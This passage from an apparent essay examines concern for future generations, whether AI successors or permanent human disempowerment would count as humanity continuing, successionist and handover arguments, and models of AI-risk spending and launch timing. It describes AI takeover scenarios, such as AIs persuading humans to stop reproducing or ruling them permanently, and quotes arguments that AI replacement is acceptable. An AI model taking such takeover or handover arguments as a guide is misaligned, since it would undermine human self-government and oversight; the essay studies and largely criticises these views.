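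Older people did not always put themselves first. Cropper and colleagues also asked people to choose between curing diseases that kill the young and diseases that kill 60-year-olds. The median respondent thought saving one 20-year-old was worth as much as saving about seven 60-year-olds, and this did not depend on the respondent's age. If even older people think the young should come first, grandparents may well care more about their grandchildren than their grandchildren care about them, which would count against Bostrom's suggestion that love between the old and the young might cancel out. But the question was about strangers, and people may feel quite differently about their own grandmothers.

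### Money in the distant future

The sceptical commenter on LessWrong also cited how people handle their own money. In the American national survey, respondents imagined winning a lottery and chose between $10,000 now and a larger sum in five or ten years. Over five years, the median person discounted money at about 20% a year, compared with 17% for lives. People who always took the immediate $10,000 in these hypothetical choices also tended to discount lives more heavily.

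Impatient people may still care a lot about their descendants. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting one's own future welfare from discounting the welfare of other people who will be alive in the future. A man who runs up a large credit-card bill is unfair to himself at sixty, but he may still worry about the world his granddaughter will live in. He might also give her $1,000 now rather than leave her $3,000 in his will because she needs it for rent. He would then be discounting the later money out of concern for her, because it would do her less good.

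Home purchases offer evidence over much longer periods. In Britain and Singapore, people can buy a home permanently, as a freehold, or on a lease, commonly of 99 to 999 years. A buyer who chooses a freehold over an otherwise identical home with a 100-year lease pays extra for the home's value more than a century from now. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), economists Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel compared the prices of such homes and found that 100-year leases sold for at least 10% less than freeholds. This implies that buyers discount income a century away at less than 2.6% a year.

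That is a surprisingly large premium for something that begins after the buyer's death. If buyers had discounted future rents at an annual rate 5 percentage points above expected rent growth, rents after the first century would have made up less than 1% of the home's value.

Even so, the premium need not reflect any concern for descendants. A childless woman who plans to move in ten years has just as much reason to pay it, because the next buyer will pay it too. Each owner only needs to expect that somebody will want the home later, much as Corvino's investors in Amazon only needed to expect future shoppers. Some buyers surely want to leave a permanent home to their families, but the price doesn't show how many.

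Neither the survey figures nor the housing figures isolate how much people care about later generations. Over a century, the median person in Cropper's telephone survey discounted lives at nearly 4% a year, while house buyers discounted rents at less than 2.6%. This difference is poor evidence that people care more about future rents than about future lives, because the buyers could sell their claim on those rents and the survey respondents had doubts about technology and pollution.

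### Agreeing that the future matters

Psychologists usually ask people about their attitudes instead of offering them a trade-off. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier research showing that people who want to leave a better world behind are more likely to hold attitudes that favour the future and to act on them, for instance by protecting the environment or joining social movements. This makes it less likely that people express such attitudes without meaning them. It does not show that the attitudes would persist if they required a large sacrifice, since many of the same actions also help people now, and activists may enjoy the company of others in their movement.

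General statements of concern are especially easy to agree with. A commenter on *The long term future*, an attitude survey published on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that people quite often agree with both a statement and another written to express the opposite view. Someone might agree that future people matter as much as people today, and a minute later agree that people alive now matter more. The survey's author shared the worry and planned to include reversed statements in any later version. Surveys that make people choose between programmes avoid this particular problem, because respondents can't choose both.

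The same worry affects questions about how many generations ahead people care. An answer of "seven" or "all of them" shows how far a person's concern extends but not how strong it is. Someone who cares about every generation might give later people a weight of 0.9 or 0.3. Putting a number on the strength of concern is more informative, but the large American survey did this only up to a hundred years ahead, and the large British one only as far as grandchildren. Most of the people who would die or never be born because of an extinction fall beyond those limits.

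### Wanting there to be later people

All the choices between programmes concern people who will exist anyway. There is much less evidence about whether people want later generations to exist, and it comes mostly from judgments about imagined cases.

Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested the neutral attitude that Narveson defended and that Broome called our most common intuition. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), they report nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, rather than morally neutral. They also gave suffering extra weight, since they thought a population needs more happy than unhappy people for its existence to be good overall.

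This counts against the idea that ordinary people share Narveson's view. Many people will say that having a child is a private matter and that nobody does wrong by declining, but they can still think that another happy person makes the world better. Similarly, a couple can believe that there would be more good music in the world if they took up the violin, and feel no duty to practise. The experiments do not show how much better people think the world becomes, or what they would give up to make it so. Someone who would add a million happy people to an imaginary planet when it requires no sacrifice might not accept higher taxes to do the same.

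Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) studied attitudes to human extinction more directly. They developed a Longtermism Beliefs Scale, which measures how far someone agrees with advocating for the welfare of distant generations. Across a series of studies, people with higher scores were more concerned about threats of extinction and judged extinction more negatively, even in a distant hypothetical future. They also felt more responsible for humanity's long-term survival and were more supportive of policies that protect future people.

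People who care more about the welfare of later generations also seem to tend to care more about whether those generations exist, although philosophers can separate the two concerns. But this correlation shows only that some people care more than others, not whether the average person cares a lot or a little. It is also not very surprising, since people who endorse longtermist statements on a questionnaire could be expected to disapprove of extinction a few minutes later. Schubert and colleagues found that many people do not judge extinction uniquely worse than near-extinction unless something prompts them to think about the long term, which gives the sceptical commenter some support.

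Habryka's infertility question, which closely resembles Scheffler's case, would be a good one to ask the public. If people over sixty who never wanted grandchildren called the outcome a catastrophe even when assured of care in old age, their answer would be hard to explain by family love or fear for themselves.

Even that answer would settle only half of the LessWrong dispute. The commenter's doubt was about what people would sacrifice, and people can call something a catastrophe without being willing to give up much to prevent it. A second question could ask how many years of their own lives they would give up to prevent the infertility, or what yearly tax they would pay. Two people who describe the end of humanity as equally terrible might answer "one year" and "ten."

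## Whether survival without control, or AI successors, would count as continuation

In Scheffler's infertility case, nobody comes after the last humans. If AI systems ended humanity, they might outlast it and go on running cities, doing physics and perhaps reading Ana's history books for millions of years. How much would then be lost depends on what people want to continue when they say they want humanity to go on.

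Consider three possible outcomes:

- **Replacement.** AIs persuade people to stop having children. The last humans die comfortably in about 2150, and AIs with a civilisation of their own inherit the Earth. (A violent takeover would also kill billions of people.)
- **Permanent disempowerment.** Billions of humans live long, comfortable lives, but AIs make all the important decisions and people can never take control back.
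- **A modest human future.** People stay in charge and live decently on Earth for 10,000 years, a billion in each century, but never settle other stars or achieve much else that they could have.

| What someone wants to continue | Replacement | Permanent disempowerment | Modest human future |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now alive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their families | Only for about a century | For as long as the AIs allow | Yes |
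| Human culture | Perhaps, if the AIs take it up | Yes, though AIs may produce most of it | Yes |
| Human self-government | No | No | Yes |
| Good lives for minds of any kind | Possibly far more than humans could provide | Depends on what the AIs do elsewhere | About a millionth of the possible total |

Most people presumably want several of these things, but it matters which of them they would give up first.

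### Barnett's comparison with ordinary generations

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the ethics of AI, thinks that many longtermists appeal to the last row of the table when their real concern is for humans. They usually argue that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long delay in building advanced AI. Barnett's objection goes roughly like this:

1. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave no civilisation, so all the value of later lives would be lost.
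2. AIs that took over from humans would probably carry on a civilisation, and might spread it across the galaxy.
3. An impartial utilitarian cares whether beings have well-being or preferences, and doesn't care about their species or whether they run on neurons or silicon.
4. Many future AIs may well have preferences that matter, since companies have strong economic reasons to build AIs that pursue complex goals.
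5. So replacement by AI need not destroy most of the future's value, and people who assume that it would are favouring the human species.

He also compares replacement by AI successors to the ordinary turnover of generations. Everyone now alive will die, and by 2150 the world will belong to people who don't exist yet. Some of their values would appal us, but hardly anyone calls this a catastrophe. If strangers are going to take over anyway, it isn't obvious why so much should depend on whether they are human. Barnett thinks caring about the species over and above its members resembles nationalism that puts the nation's survival before the welfare of its people.

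Barnett thinks it would be terrible for living people if AIs killed them. He also accepts that a utilitarian could consistently prefer a human future if AIs turned out to lack consciousness or to suffer, but he objects that people rarely give evidence for expecting either. He is himself partial to his family, his friends and many other living people, but he doesn't extend this partiality to humans who don't exist yet, and he doubts that most people care much about the species either.

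This argument is strong against a longtermist who cares only about the number of good lives. Someone who mourns 100 quadrillion lost lives because there are so many of them has no obvious reason to insist that they be human. But ordinary concern for descendants is partial. Maya's parents want a grandson, and someone else being just as happy in 2150 would not satisfy that wish.

Still, the argument implies that if replacement would be bad because people are attached to humans, how bad it is depends on how strong and widespread that attachment is. The 100 quadrillion lives can't also be counted as a loss, because there may be just as many lives if humans are replaced.

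Even an impartial person need not see the AIs' lives as a gain, because Frick's and Narveson's reasons for being neutral about creating happy people apply equally to AIs. If Frick and Narveson are right, people do not fail anyone by declining to create a civilisation of happy machines.

### AIs as humanity's children

The idea that machines could be our descendants goes back much further than Barnett. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to a post-biological age in which "the children of our minds" would flourish. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes that phrase, along with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's view that succession to AI is inevitable and people should not resist it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AIs would descend from us culturally if not genetically, and that our biological descendants will also drift away from our values.

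People who welcome such a succession are now called successionists. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a New York symposium organised by Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. In October 2026 Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humans, although he didn't quite say so.

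Some people who hope for a posthuman future are not successionists. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, describes a larger movement in Silicon Valley whose members want posthumans to be existing people who have been transformed, for example by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. These people hope to be part of the posthuman future themselves, whereas Faggella's successor need not include anyone who was ever human.

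Whether an AI could count as a descendant depends on why descent matters. Crocker explains that Scheffler isn't concerned with particular bloodlines and rejects a purely biological view of our successors as "reductionist". But Scheffler thinks people want a chain of human beings who are "causally related in familiar ways" to those before and after them. Bennett likewise wanted the future to contain "animals descended from members of my species", not just any creatures that fitted the same description. An AI that learned from everything humans had written would owe its existence to humans, but not in a familiar way.

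Crocker doubts that the familiar way is essential. If scientists cloned people from Egyptian mummies, those people would be born thousands of years out of order, but he sees no reason to love them less as fellow humans. He also imagines aliens crash-landing among the last, ageing humans in James's novel. The aliens eagerly take up human culture, from arguing about whether Hamlet was really mad to helping a man collect beer bottle caps. Crocker thinks the humans would still regret dying out, but less than if their whole culture were dying with them. If AIs were the heirs instead, he thinks almost everything would depend on whether a machine can be conscious.

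This seems right about culture, and it suggests which of the activities in Scheffler's argument could keep their point if AIs replaced humans. Ana would have readers, and a physicist could hope that the AIs would finish her theory. But a cancer researcher's work would lose its point, because the AIs can't have cancer, and a couple who wanted grandchildren would not get them.

In a footnote, Scheffler imagines a new species of nonhuman persons appearing as humans die out. He thinks this might be "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as human survival. One reason is that the new species probably wouldn't give people "a personalized relation to the future". People who expect their friends, nation or religious tradition to outlast them can imagine that they would feel socially at home if they somehow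 turned up in the future. Scheffler's caregiver robots don't test whether successors would count as continuation, because their job is to look after the last humans, not to succeed them.

That reason weakens over time. A farmer from 1026 would hardly feel at home in 2026, and Ana might find it easier to talk to an AI that had learned from twenty-first-century books than to a human in the year 5000. Scheffler's other point is stronger. He says people want humans to survive even though they know later cultures will change in ways they wouldn't welcome, so shared values can't be all they care about.

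Calling AIs our children also isn't enough to support successionism. Parents who have a second child do not become willing to lose the first. If people came to love AIs as their children, they would have a reason to want the AIs to live well, but not a reason to give up Maya's grandchildren for them.

### Preferring one's own kind

The most direct reply to the charge of favouring a species is to admit it. Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, agrees that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to defend. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, and she compares this to preferring her own relatives. She wouldn't let anyone sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she feels the same about humanity.

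This also answers Barnett's comparison with nationalism. Many Welsh speakers want Welsh to survive, and knowing that their great-grandchildren will be just as happy speaking English wouldn't comfort them. They can want Welsh to survive without thinking that English speakers matter less. Nationalism becomes ugly when people sacrifice others to the nation. Attachment to humanity would become ugly in the same way if it led people to enslave conscious AIs or force women to have children, but wanting humans to continue doesn't involve doing either.

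Panickssery would accept a very gradual improvement of humanity if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the next, much as humans evolved from apes. She contrasts this with chimps who raise llamas for meat until the llamas grow so clever and virtuous that they peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. The llamas may well be better than the chimps, but from the chimps' side the outcome is wrong because nothing of theirs has continued. Ordinary generational change meets both of her conditions, whereas a human generation that freely chose AI heirs would meet only one, since it would endorse the AIs without being their ancestor in the sense she cares about.

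She describes her preference as biologically hardwired, which is a weak point because having an instinct doesn't show that anyone should act on it. One commenter replied that he also has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. But most people who reflect on their love for their families still endorse it, while few endorse the urge to hurt opponents, and love of humanity looks more like love of family.

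Psychology may also help explain why some people welcome AI successors. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Jan Kulveit, suggests that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and that ideas which present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable spread partly because they relieve the pain. Successionism could still be correct even if this explanation is true.

### What the successors would be like

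Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI minds could matter as much as human ones, but they still oppose AI replacing humanity. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that humanity should build superintelligence one day, and that they are horrified by the thought of people enslaving machines that think and feel. But they expect a superintelligence built soon would have no interest in anyone's welfare. They think it might not be conscious, and even if it were, they doubt it would want to fill the universe with flourishing minds.

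Soares illustrates this with a story in which an AI burns every human for fuel and then destroys young alien civilisations too. It uses their stars to run endless puppet shows, which satisfy odd drives it picked up in training. No two shows are alike, but nobody watches them, not even the AI, because it never had feelings and has long since taken itself apart. Someone who cares about all kinds of minds has as much reason to prevent this as someone who cares only about humans.

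The story also shows that people who say they want to prevent human extinction may agree on little. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, humanity would survive for at least as long as Soares's AI did. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include nonbiological descendants, but only if their moral status is at least comparable to ours, which would exclude an AI without feelings.

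Barnett replies to such pessimism that future AIs won't be a random sample of possible minds, because they will learn from human data and developers will shape them. Since nobody knows how their values will turn out, he thinks people should suspend judgment instead of assuming the worst. But ignorance about an irreversible step is usually a reason to find out more before taking it. Suppose an AI civilisation has a one in five chance of being ten times as good as a human one, and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is twice that of a human future, so an impartial person might accept it. If a few decades of research could raise the chance to four in five, the expected value would be eight times as high as a human future's, and the same person should want to wait, unless the delay would do too much harm in other ways.

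A commenter on Barnett's *A reflection on the posts I have written* similarly argues that even someone who thinks an AI takeover might be acceptable should care a great deal about which AIs take over, especially whether they have social instincts and can form peaceful coalitions.

### Living comfortably under AI rule

Many people who work on AI want humans to survive but expect them to lose control. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to permanent disempowerment once superintelligence arrives, and thought it much better than everybody dying. Some people go further and favour handing over control, a position known as handoverism. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction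 for itself and for humanity.

If the AI really understood what was good for people and cared about it, human government would mean more wars, more poverty and more preventable disease than government by the AI. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Alexander's proposal assumes that this has already been established, so her question is an objection to trying the proposal, and doesn't show that the result would be bad if it worked.

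From the point of view of family love, a benevolent handover looks quite good. Maya, her son and his daughter would all live long, comfortable lives. Even if the AIs stopped all human births in 2150, the first of Maya's descendants to lose the chance to have children would be a great-great-grandchild born in 2146, whom Maya's parents will never meet.

The main worry for families is how long the arrangement would last, because people could do nothing if the AIs stopped supporting them. If there were a 1% chance of that in each generation, the arrangement would have a 98% chance of lasting two generations, but only a 74% chance of lasting thirty and a 37% chance of lasting a hundred. Someone who loves humanity would find this risk alarming, even if someone who thinks mainly of grandchildren would barely notice it. However, humans in charge of their own affairs might do no better.

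Attachment to self-government is different, because a handover violates it even if nothing ever goes wrong. People can value self-government even when they have almost no individual influence. Hardly anybody has any control over humanity's direction now, since a single vote almost never decides an election and nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution. But people under colonial rule had as little individual influence after independence as before it, and many of them still cared enormously about independence. They wanted decisions about their country to be made by people like themselves, whom they could argue with and vote out. A permanent handover would take this away from every later generation as well, and Teslo doubts that most of humanity would ever have consented to it.

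Disempowerment could also damage the activities that Scheffler thinks depend on later generations, even though those generations would exist. There would still be cancer patients, but an AI would find the cure instead of the researcher. Ana's readers might prefer histories written by AIs. Teslo worries that there is no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. Ana might therefore lose more than she expects in a comfortable future without human control, even though her children would be safe.

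Support for a handover seems to be concentrated among people close to the industry. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety favour a handover, and reports that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has rejected it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not building superintelligence.

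### What the public says about replacement

Polls suggest that most Americans dislike these prospects. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a survey that asked people to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI. Human replacement, extinction, enfeeblement and the concentration of power were among the highest rated. The polling firm Blue Rose Research later asked just over 2,000 Americans about the utopias that people in Silicon Valley hope for. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that respondents did not find them desirable.

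It is hard to tell from such answers what people want to continue. Somebody who objects to "replacement" may be thinking of a violent takeover or of losing a job, rather than a peaceful succession by conscious machines that love Shakespeare. Loss of control is not everyone's main concern either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters leaned towards economic disruption when asked whether that or AI escaping human control worried them more.

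### A modest future that lasts

A modest human future, in which families, languages and elections went on for 10,000 years but nobody settled another star, would give most people nearly everything they want from humanity's survival. Few parents would feel that their descendants had suffered a catastrophe because they never left for other stars. Some people would be disappointed if science stalled, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be dystopian to lock civilisation into the values of twenty-first-century humans for ever. But a modest civilisation could still make discoveries and change its values.

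On the longtermist view, humans who survived without control would have lost most of what matters, since a vast future would contain about a million times as many lives. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers a permanent loss of that future as well as extinction. A longtermist who counts AI lives equally could even prefer that AIs replace humans, provided that the AIs lived well and spread across the galaxy. Most parents would prefer that humans survive, even without control.

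The two sides might be able to share the universe, because ordinary concern needs so little of it. A commenter on Panickssery's essay proposed dividing it between two characters, Mundane Mandy, who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, and Galaxy-brain Gavin, who is impartial and indifferent to what minds are made of. Mandy would get everything within a billion light years and Gavin the rest. Another commenter objected that Mandy doesn't want to risk everything she cares about for a small chance of Gavin's utopia. A larger share would not answer this objection, since she already has most of what she wants and could lose it before there was anything to divide.

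## What concern for descendants changes in assessments of AI risk

Mandy would rather keep what she has than gamble on Gavin's utopia, but how much risk she should accept depends partly on whom she counts besides the living. A society can spend money to make AI less dangerous, and it can also accept some danger for possible benefits such as much longer lives. Economists have modelled the first choice and Bostrom has modelled the second, both starting with people now alive. Adding later generations to these models shows how much counting them changes the results.

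### Spending to make AI safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Many experts think that AI poses at least as much danger over the next decade or two. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person.

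Money may not buy that much safety, so Jones builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years and then face a single risk of extinction. In his main case he assumes that:

- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- No amount of spending can remove half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would halve the removable part, and spending the same again would halve what was left of it.
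- The rest of an average person's life is worth 180 times what they consume in a year.

People should keep spending until another dollar does as much good when they consume it as when they spend it on safety. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this works out as

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP. Under the assumptions in the list, spending is much more effective than that, and the best share is 15.8% of GDP, or more than $13,000 per American each year. Over the decade this removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%.

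The calculation so far counts only people already alive. Jones then adds one future generation as large as the present population, and values a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises the best share to 29.5% of GDP. He describes the change as tripling the value at stake, but the multiple in his solution is closer to 3.7, because living people will be ten years older when the risk arrives.

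Spending grows by less than a factor of two because each additional year's worth of GDP spent removes only half as much risk as the one before, and because people who have already given up a quarter of their income find it harder to give up more. The extra spending lowers the risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%. Jones stops at one generation, but his equations give spending of about 38% of GDP for three generations and about 59% for thirty.

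Jones calls this degree of altruism "quite limited", which is true in the sense that a generational weight of only 0.5 makes all later generations together count as much as the present one. But the increase from 15.8% to 29.5% would cost each American more than $11,000 a year, while Shulman and Thornley's example of altruistic willingness to pay was $5. Someone who shares Narveson's neutrality about making happy people would add nothing for the unborn and stay at 15.8%.

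Jones is uncertain about nearly all his assumptions, so he also ran ten million simulations varying them. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%. He repeated the simulations with one future generation added, and again with living people only but a risk of up to 10%.

| | Living people only | With one future generation | Living people only, risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
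| Simulations in which spending nothing is best | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations in which at least 1% of GDP is best | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Assuming a higher risk raises spending slightly more than adding a generation does, so disagreement about how dangerous AI is may affect the budget more than disagreement about whether the unborn count.

Concern for later generations affects the decision to spend on reducing AI risk most when that spending looks least promising. In Jones's main case, people would pay 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. As a rough rule, he multiplies this by the number of years of spending (10) and by the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), which gives 3. Spending nothing is best if the result is below 1. If people could remove only a tenth of the total risk instead of half, the result would fall to 0.6 and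 they should spend nothing. But if counting later generations tripled the value at stake, the result would rise to 1.8 and they should spend something.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of American spending over a decade would reduce by at least 0.1 percentage points the chance that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI kills at least five billion people. They value the American lives this would save at $646 billion. About $517 billion of that benefit would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if people not yet born were given no weight.

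That spending comes to about $1,200 per American over the whole decade, less than a tenth of the amount recommended for a single year in Jones's main case. A government could spend far more than that before it needed to appeal to concern for descendants to justify spending more.

### Risking death for a much longer life

Living people could lose centuries of life if superintelligence is never built, whereas safety spending costs them only money. In his simplest model, Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

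Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability *p*. Launching then gives the average person (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years of life in expectation, and never launching gives 40 years. Launching gives more expected years if *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom denies that this makes a 97% risk acceptable. He says the model shows only which choice gives people more years on average, and he writes in his paper that its analysis does not by itself support any policy. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, even though the toss would not change their average number of remaining years. His later models allow for this by giving less value to each extra year of a very long life.

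The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%.

### Adding later generations to the gamble

Bostrom's model leaves out everyone unborn. The following extension, which is not his, includes them. Let *D* be the total number of years that later people will live if humanity survives, divided by the number of people now alive. If each generation is as large as the present population and its members live 80 years, one generation gives *D* = 80 and three give *D* = 240. Suppose for now that superintelligence does not affect how long these later people live.

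Never launching then gives 40 + *D* years per living person. Launching gives 1,400 + *D* years if it goes well and nothing if it doesn't. It is better on average if

(1 − *p*)(1,400 + *D*) > 40 + *D*,

which rearranges to

*p* < 1,360/(1,400 + *D*).

The 1,360 is what living people stand to gain, and 1,400 + *D* is everything a failed launch would destroy. The table's last column repeats the calculation for a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to living people's lives, which makes the limit 20/(60 + *D*).

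| Later generations counted | *D* | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years | Highest risk worth taking for 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97% | 33% |
| One | 80 | 92% | 14% |
| Three | 240 | 83% | 7% |
| Thirty | 2,400 | 36% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.2% | 0.0025% |

In Bostrom's model, someone who counts their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren in full, or an endless series of generations in which each counts three-quarters as much as the last, would still accept an extinction risk of up to 83% for the sake of 1,400-year lives. Hardly anyone would accept that in practice. This much concern for descendants is therefore not enough to make the model match ordinary caution, because three generations of 80-year lives total only 240 years, compared with a gain of 1,360. If the gain is only 20 years, the same concern lowers the highest acceptable risk from 33% to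 7%.

### Whether descendants would gain too

The assumption that superintelligence would do nothing for later people's lifespans is hard to defend. If superintelligence let living people reach 1,400, their grandchildren could presumably do the same. With one later generation that lives 1,400 years after a successful launch but only 80 without one, launching gives (1 − *p*) × 2,800 years and never launching gives 120. The limit goes back up to 96%. Adding more such generations never lowers it below 94%, since each would live 17.5 times as long after a successful launch.

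This is the opposite of what one might expect from someone who cares about descendants. Maya's parents would like their grandson to live for 1,400 years, but it is hard to imagine them accepting a 90% chance that he is never born in exchange for that. Their wish for him to exist does not seem to grow in proportion to how long he might live. For someone like Frick, who values humanity's survival as an end, longer lives for future people would not make up for a high risk that there will be none.

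Limited space may change the calculation even for someone who only adds up years of life. Suppose the Earth can support only so many people at once. If everyone lives 17.5 times as long, there is room for far fewer births, and the total number of years depends on how long humanity lasts, not on how long each person lives. Launching would then add nothing to the total, so it would not be worth any risk, although living people would gain enormously at the expense of those who would have replaced them.

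A similar issue arises in an earlier paper by Jones, which compares the economic growth AI might bring with the risk of extinction. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, explains that in Jones's framework population growth directly offsets extinction risk, because both affect how many people there are. If AI increased the population by 1% a year, that growth would cancel out a 1% yearly extinction risk. This follows from total utilitarianism, but someone who loves humanity would hardly think a larger population made up for the risk of extinction.

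Houlden also describes a case in which counting future generations more heavily makes people more cautious. In it, the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, so later generations will be rich anyway, and the more weight they get, the more there is to lose by gambling on AI. As with *D*, the result depends on how much of the good in later people's lives they would have had without AI.

Humanity may also die out for reasons other than AI. Suppose that without superintelligence there is a 10% chance of this happening before any later generation is born, and that a successful launch would remove this risk. With three generations of 80-year lives, the highest AI risk worth taking rises only from 83% to 84%. With 10,000 generations it rises from 0.2% to about 10%, because a longtermist will accept nearly as much extinction risk from AI as AI would remove from other sources.

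### Launching now or waiting a year

Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, think humanity should build superintelligence one day. It is therefore more useful to compare launching it now with launching it later, when it might be safer.

Bostrom also models this, giving each person a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year until the launch and 1 in 1,400 afterwards. The risk that the launch kills everyone falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. If it starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, living people's life expectancy is highest if they wait about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait for them is 9.4 years. When research would achieve little, or the risk is already low, launching at once is best for them.

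This model can also include later generations, though Bostrom again leaves them out. Suppose a launch today would carry a 10% risk.

1. During a year's wait, 2.5% of living people die. Each of them loses a 90% chance of 1,400 more years, or 1,260 years. Averaged over everyone alive, the loss is 31.5 years.
2. Nearly everyone also lives through the year of waiting, which adds back about one year, so the net cost is 30.5 years.
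3. Each percentage point by which the wait reduces the risk saves a hundredth of 1,400 + *D* years.
4. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 30.5/(1,400 + *D*).

The formula does not account for slightly fewer living people remaining to benefit from the safer launch, but including this changes none of the rounded figures below.

The result depends heavily on the assumed yearly death rate. Bostrom chose 2.5% because a constant rate of 1 in 40 gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people die old, so far fewer die in any one year than this rate implies. He reports that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion. At that rate, a one-year wait means a loss of less than nine years per person instead of 30.5.

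| Later generations counted | Fall in risk needed if 2.5% die each year | Fall in risk needed if 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Three | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Thirty | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.004 points | 0.001 points |

Suppose a year of safety research would lower the risk from 10% to 9%. Waiting is worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate only for someone who counts more than about twenty later generations, but at the actual rate it is worthwhile even for someone who counts none. Counting three generations makes little difference in either column, so for anyone whose concern stops at great-grandchildren, using the correct death rate matters more than counting those three generations. The 0.8% death rate applies only to short waits, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

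Concern for descendants makes more difference over longer periods. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's eight-month delay grows to about two years if three later generations count, ten years if thirty count, and 77 years if 10,000 count. Most people now alive would be dead before a launch 77 years from now. These figures assume his death rate of 2.5%, and the shorter delays would be longer at today's death rate.

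The figures also assume that nothing else threatens humanity during the wait. If engineered diseases or war had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, someone who counts 10,000 generations would accept a year's wait only if it reduced the risk from AI by almost 0.1 percentage points, about 25 times the figure in the table. For someone who counts only three generations, the required reduction would barely change.

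Houlden studied the same choice in economic terms, for an AI that would raise growth to 30% a year but carry a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause that lowered this risk to 0.95% or 0.9% was worthwhile only if extra consumption remained fairly valuable as people got richer. Even then, either later welfare had to be discounted lightly or the pause had to lower the risk to 0.9%. A low discount rate gives weight to future generations in this calculation, but it did not justify a pause by itself.

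### How much safety a small sacrifice buys

A commenter on Bostrom's paper tested what happens if people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and concluded that the paper's results are very sensitive to concern for those generations. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Living people maximize their life expectancy, at 774 years, by launching after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. If they accept 696 years instead, they can wait nearly 22 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 16%.

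Such a modest sacrifice halves the danger because, close to the date that is best for the living, the years they lose by dying before a somewhat later launch are nearly balanced by the years they gain from its greater safety. Anyone who cares even slightly about later people therefore has a reason to launch later than the living would choose for themselves, provided that delay does not increase other dangers.

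A 10% sacrifice here means giving up 78 years of expected life, nearly twice what the average person has left without superintelligence. It is hard to guess whether people would think of it as a tenth of a long life they may never get or as a whole ordinary lifetime.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculations

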